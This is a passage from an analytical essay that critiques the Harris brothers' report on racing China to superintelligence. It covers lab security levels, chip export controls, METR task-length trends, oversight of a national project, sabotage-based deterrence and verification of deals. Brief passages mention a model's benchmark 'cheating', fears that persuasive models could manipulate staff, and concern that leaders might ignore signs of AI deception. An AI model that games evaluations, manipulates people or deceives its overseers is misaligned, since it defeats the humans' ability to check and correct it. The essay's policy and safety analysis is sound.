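| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
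| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

SL5 requires a completely isolated network for the weights, frequent inspection of devices and formal verification of important hardware. A former operative of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, told the brothers that even people who knew both the RAND report and cybersecurity underestimated how hard this would be. Another cyber operative said that current clusters were "not even close to being close". The scale covers only theft of weights, so a lab could reach SL5 and still lose its building to sabotage.

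The brothers' timing argument relies mainly on one security expert who works with the labs. In early 2025 that expert thought the next generation of models might already need SL4, which would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. One reason is that eavesdroppers can pick up the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. A standard defense is to leave space between the machines and the outer walls, and an owner who has not done so may have to knock down walls. Chip designers were also already finalizing the processors for 2026 and later, before anyone had specified what protections to include.

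Harris and Harris expected the decisive training runs between 2026 and 2028. Even SL4 would arrive in April 2027, two years after their report and partway through that period. Jeremie Harris estimated that a data center takes about 18 months to build, so a secure one begun in December 2026 would open in mid-2028, near the end of the period. The argument is sound if the forecast is right, but decisive runs in the 2030s would leave time to build more carefully.

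Fist (2025), of the think tank Institute for Progress, reached a similar conclusion in testimony to Congress two weeks before the brothers' report. Existing government data centers for classified work are secure but small, while AI data centers are large and built for speed. Fist wanted the Energy Department to pilot facilities that are both secure and large, and to set security requirements against theft and sabotage by states. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and the SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, has been drafting its own. No frontier lab appears to have announced reaching SL5.

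### Power plants and lawsuits

A secure data center also needs electricity. Energy specialists told Harris and Harris that a gas plant of several hundred megawatts took five to seven years to set up, but could take just over two if the government removed permitting and supply obstacles. The brothers believed gas turbines could supply 3 to 5 gigawatts at a single site, enough for about two million H100 chips. In December 2024, Energy Department officials had told them that no single site could get more than 1 gigawatt within a couple of years. The brothers guessed the officials were considering only low-carbon sources, and pointed to Elon Musk's xAI, which had used turbines to open its Memphis data center in record time.

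Memphis was a much smaller project, and local critics accused xAI of running turbines without permits and worsening the city's smog. The brothers called regulation the main obstacle, but they also wrote that turbines were sold out across the market, a shortage that exemptions from environmental review would not fix. GE Vernova, one of the few large manufacturers, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, equal to several years of production. Faster permits would help, but probably not enough to make two years the normal time.

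The brothers also blamed lawsuits. Former counterintelligence and special operations personnel told them that Chinese entities were paying American environmental groups, through intermediaries, to delay data centers and other projects with lawsuits. Most of the groups supposedly did not know the source of the money. On Rogan's program, the brothers extended the claim to every protest group of this kind.

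The Fox News article they cited in the report supports much less. It is about Energy Foundation China, a nonprofit registered in San Francisco and run largely from Beijing, which has made grants to American climate organizations. Some of its senior staff used to work for the Chinese government, but much of its money comes from Western foundations. Funding climate work is also not the same as funding lawsuits against data centers. The brothers named no cases, though their sources could know of real ones, since covert funding would be hard to find in tax filings.

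The claim about every group is not credible. The research project Data Center Watch counted 142 activist groups opposing data centers in 24 states in a 2025 study. Many consist of neighbors worried about noise, water and electricity bills. Homeowners in Prince William County, Virginia, which posted the brothers' report on its website, sued over a vast data center development. They had an obvious reason to sue without any help from Beijing, because the development was next to their houses. A judge voided the rezoning in August 2025 because the county had not given proper public notice.

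### Keeping chips from China

Harris and Harris wanted to protect America's supply chain and restrict China's. US export controls already limited sales of advanced AI chips, partly through an "entity list" of companies that American suppliers may not serve without a license. Chinese buyers got around the list by setting up subsidiaries and shell companies that were not on it. The research firm SemiAnalysis had also found that two factories owned by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, worked as one plant, with a bridge carrying wafers between them, but only one was on the list.

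The brothers found another loophole in rules the Biden administration issued in January 2025. These capped some countries' imports at 50,000 advanced chips but did not count orders of fewer than 1,700, so a buyer with enough subsidiaries could order as many as it liked. The Trump administration scrapped the rules that May.

Harris and Harris proposed replacing blacklists with selective whitelists, so that suppliers could sell only to customers the government had already approved. A new shell company would then start with no access, whereas under a blacklist officials have to discover it before they can stop it. The brothers wanted this approach to cover chip factories, chip designers and the makers of the optical machines that print circuits.

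The best evidence that export controls work comes from the Chinese companies they target. Fist told Congress that DeepSeek's founder had said the company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips". Fist considered the controls the main, and perhaps only, obstacle to China matching American AI. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also required exporters to get a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule targets another workaround, in which Chinese labs rent controlled chips in other countries. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times.

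There are serious arguments against tightening the chip export controls further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but the controls do give Chinese customers a reason to buy domestically. Scarcity also encourages developers to use chips more efficiently, and the Harrises themselves credited DeepSeek with techniques that made its training more than ten times as efficient. A whitelist would block legitimate sales by American and allied companies along with illicit ones, and those companies might respond by designing products without American parts.

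China can also retaliate, which would hurt because, by the brothers' own account, the United States depends on Chinese parts. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which would have closed much of the subsidiary loophole. Ten days later Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics, motors and weapons. That November the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. A whitelist would go much further than the suspended ownership rule.

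## A national project to win the race

The Harris brothers did not think better security and tighter chip controls would be enough. They expected China to let an American lab do most of the work, copy what it needed, sabotage the lab and finish first. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, considered this the most likely outcome if nothing changed. The brothers wrote that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the labs are secure.

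Each step in this sequence depends on the ones before it. Even if each of the four steps had an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have only about a 41% chance. The final step may be the hardest for China, because a thief with a nearly finished model still needs chips to complete and run it. The brothers themselves noted that the United States could get better results than a thief from the same stolen weights by running them with more computing power.

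### The timeline

The brothers' projection of month-long research tasks by 2027 depends heavily on how quickly the length of tasks that AI completes half the time keeps doubling:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, April 2025 | 4 months | Autumn 2027 |
| One hour, April 2025 | 7 months | Summer 2029 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | Summer 2027 |

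The slower pace came from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found a doubling time of 207 days since 2019. They thought progress might have sped up in 2024, and expected AI to complete month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The brothers chose the faster, more recent rate, and so far they have been right. In a January revision, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was down to 3.6 months. At the brothers' pace, the task length would have been about 27 hours by then.

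The figures for individual models are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 when it counted it as success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The trend is more reliable than these figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 moves the date by a little over four months.

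However, equal multiples may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that AI went from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters less for the brothers' projection, which starts at one hour, because the odd flat stretch in Fithian's curve lies between 2 and 30 minutes.

The narrow range of tasks is a bigger problem. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, nearly all of them software work that a computer could score, and only seven were substantial machine learning research problems. The models did worse on messier tasks. They also succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. If that ratio still holds, month-long work at 80% reliability would take another 2 to 2.6 doublings. That adds seven to nine months at the current pace of one doubling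 every 3.6 months, and 14 to 18 months at the slowest pace in the table.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what is worth investigating is a large part of research, so an AI that can do a month of programming may still be some way from replacing a research team.

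But AI is already speeding up the labs' research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's finding because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the brothers' timeline looks considerably more plausible now than it did in April 2025.

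### How far behind is China?

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American labs have stronger unreleased models, and distillation may raise Chinese models' scores more than their general ability.

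The Harris brothers wanted the United States far enough ahead of China to work out how to control superintelligence before building it. A lead of three to seven months would leave very little time for that, so they proposed lengthening the lead by slowing China down.

### Two camps

On Rogan's program, the brothers described two camps in the American debate. One fears losing control of superintelligence and wants a deal with China. The other distrusts China too much to make a deal and assumes engineers will solve the control problem. The brothers thought each camp was right about the danger it feared but too relaxed about the other. They put the chance that people can control superintelligence at about 50-50.

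For their report, the brothers asked 12 current or former lab researchers how likely a loss of control was. Typical estimates ran from 10% to 80%. Researchers with a financial stake in the labs gave similar answers to those without one, which the brothers took as evidence that the worry was not a ploy to win favorable regulation. The sample was small, and they did not explain how they chose it. In the same report they called themselves optimistic that control "can be solved well enough" for a national project, which is hard to reconcile with even odds of failure.

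Someone who accepts both worries has few options, because the United States may lose control of its own system if it races, and China may carry on and lose control of its system if the United States stops alone. The brothers did not believe a deal would hold, so they concluded that the United States must be able to disrupt China's project and buy time. They wanted to extend the American lead "by any means necessary". They thought better intelligence on Chinese progress might even give the United States the choice of not building superintelligence at all, but they redacted the passage that follows.

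### What the project would look like

Others had proposed a national project before the brothers did. Aschenbrenner had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies and give them priority for scarce supplies. Harris and Harris tried to work out how such a project would run.

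The Harrises thought the Energy Department would probably have to own the project, with help from the intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command. The department already runs supercomputers and has experience with nuclear security. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage frontier research day to day. So the brothers proposed a public-private partnership in which the labs would build the models and the government would supervise security, control and the chain of command.

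Private investors would pay for most of the national project. The large cloud companies were on course to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and the brothers expected the project to cost significantly more per year. Investors would earn returns from any models that the project judged safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and AI control research, which investors have little reason to fund.

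The brothers compared oversight of the project to the command of nuclear weapons. Specialists told them that commanders below the president have authority to launch in some circumstances, so that a response is not too slow. A superintelligence project would likewise have to decide which choices an operator could make alone and which needed several signatures or an elected official. The brothers acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because a nuclear crew chooses roughly where to aim and whether to fire, while someone instructing a superintelligence could ask for almost anything. They suggested that the project would need a way to validate those instructions, but did not explain how.

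Their other safeguards were more concrete:

- Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would each sign off on major training runs.
- An official with deep technical knowledge would watch for loss of control and report directly to the project's leaders.
- Staff could not use a highly persuasive model alone, in case it manipulated them.
- Researchers who disagreed with their managers about the danger would have legal protection and direct access to the oversight team.

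The project would also need to be able to halt development after a serious breach or a warning that control was failing. This is the most important safeguard and the one most likely to fail. The brothers reported that many lab insiders already doubted that their own leaders, under commercial pressure, would act on signs of deception. A government that believed China was three months behind would face at least as much pressure to continue.

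### Deterrence by sabotage

The brothers wanted offensive operations against rival projects from the first day. Every experienced operator they spoke to said that nobody knows whether a capability works until someone uses it on a real adversary.

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010 by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Similar malware in a data center could spoil a training run without anyone noticing for weeks. Stuxnet delayed Iran's program, though by how much is still disputed, and Iran replaced the centrifuges and later enriched far more uranium.

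Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, based a theory of deterrence on the same possibility. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), no state rushes to build superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first covertly and, as a last resort, by striking its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expected China to see it coming and respond.

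The brothers accepted that rivals would sabotage each other but doubted that the threats would balance. They argued that China threatens American infrastructure more than the United States threatens China's. American data centers depend on Chinese parts, and Chinese hackers have already entered American utilities. In the report, they called the resulting standoff "potentially unstable".

Other critics questioned whether the threat would work. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubted that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on a guess about a rival's progress. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a state waiting for clear signs of rapid AI self-improvement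 could act too late, so it would have to set an earlier threshold for attacking.

The imbalance is also an argument against the brothers' plan. If China can do more damage through sabotage, the United States has a good reason to avoid trading attacks until it has protected its data centers, which would take years. Yet the brothers listed delaying China as the first of the project's three tasks and securing American research as the second.

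### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2025) made the fullest case against a national project in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argued that the assumptions behind a race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power over all others, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. If speed decides the winner, both sides will put too little effort into keeping the AI under control. And a winner that kept control of its AI would have enough power to threaten its own democracy.

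In the brothers' view, the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to winning and race only because they fear the other will. By contrast, each side in the better-known prisoner's dilemma does best by racing, whatever the other does. The brothers' own odds, a 50% chance of control, support treating the race as a trust dilemma. If a government values controlled victory at 1 and loss of control at 0, winning the race is worth 0.5. It should therefore prefer mutual restraint if it values that at more than 0.5. Many governments presumably would prefer restraint, provided they could trust it to last.

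A national project could also provoke the race it is meant to win. The Harrises admitted that it would invite China to speed up, but thought China was already racing. Their main evidence was a 1 trillion yuan Chinese investment, which they valued at $275 billion after adjusting for local prices. This was a promise by the Bank of China to finance the AI industry over five years, which is weak evidence that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence. In August 2025 China's cabinet set targets for spreading AI through the economy, which suggests that its priorities were at least partly elsewhere. The journalist Garrison Lovely had similarly complained in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the US-China commission offered little evidence of a Chinese race to human-level AI.

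The brothers answered the fear of escalation by arguing that the danger exists anyway, because no country can build what it calls a superweapon, even in a private lab, without alarming its rivals. They also drew an analogy with appeasement, the policy of conceding to an aggressor in the hope of avoiding war, and said that China treats an unanswered hostile act as permission for the next one.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained the problem with such analogies in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Firmness works against a state that wants to expand, but a state acting out of fear may take it as proof that it is in danger and arm faster. China could have both motives. The appeasement analogy supports responding to Chinese sabotage, as the brothers wanted, but it offers much less support for striking first at a Chinese lab.

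The brothers largely agreed with their critics about concentration of power. They warned that a political appointee in charge of the project might become more powerful than any leader in history. They answered that an American project could at least have checks and balances, while Xi Jinping would control a Chinese one. This is a good reason to prefer an American superintelligence to a Chinese one, but it doesn't show that the American checks would hold. Most of the section on oversight consists of questions for someone else to answer.

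### Could the two sides verify a deal?

The brothers wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They pointed out that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and that China would not discuss its nuclear buildup. A deal would need chips that report how their owners use them and that other parties could shut down remotely. The brothers thought such chips were years away but wanted the project to help develop them.

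The treaty's history is less discouraging than they suggested. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, yet by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States also detected Russia's later violation, though it couldn't make Russia stop.

Agreements could also be verified without special chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of data centers. In the brothers' own research, everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much power to hide, and intelligence specialists told them that splitting it between distant sites would make it too easy to attack. If so, each side could find the other's largest data centers without having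 to trust it.

But finding a data center does not reveal what its owner is training. Inspectors would need access that neither government has offered, and more efficient training would let a cheating country use a smaller site. Verification that would catch a giant secret project may be feasible now, but it probably wouldn't stop all dangerous research. The brothers were right to doubt a promise with no checks, but they dismissed partial agreements too quickly.

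### What governments have done since

The United States does not appear to have started a national superintelligence project. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department, which the brothers favored, to begin the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission gave the department a larger role in AI, but its purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific discovery.

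On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. A task force is much less than a project with its own secure data centers. There is no public evidence that Gladstone influenced either decision. Perrigo wrote that the 2025 report circulated in the White House, but this shows only that officials had access to it.

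The US and China have begun the kind of talks the brothers' interviewees dismissed. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

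Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included that agreement in its written statements after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).
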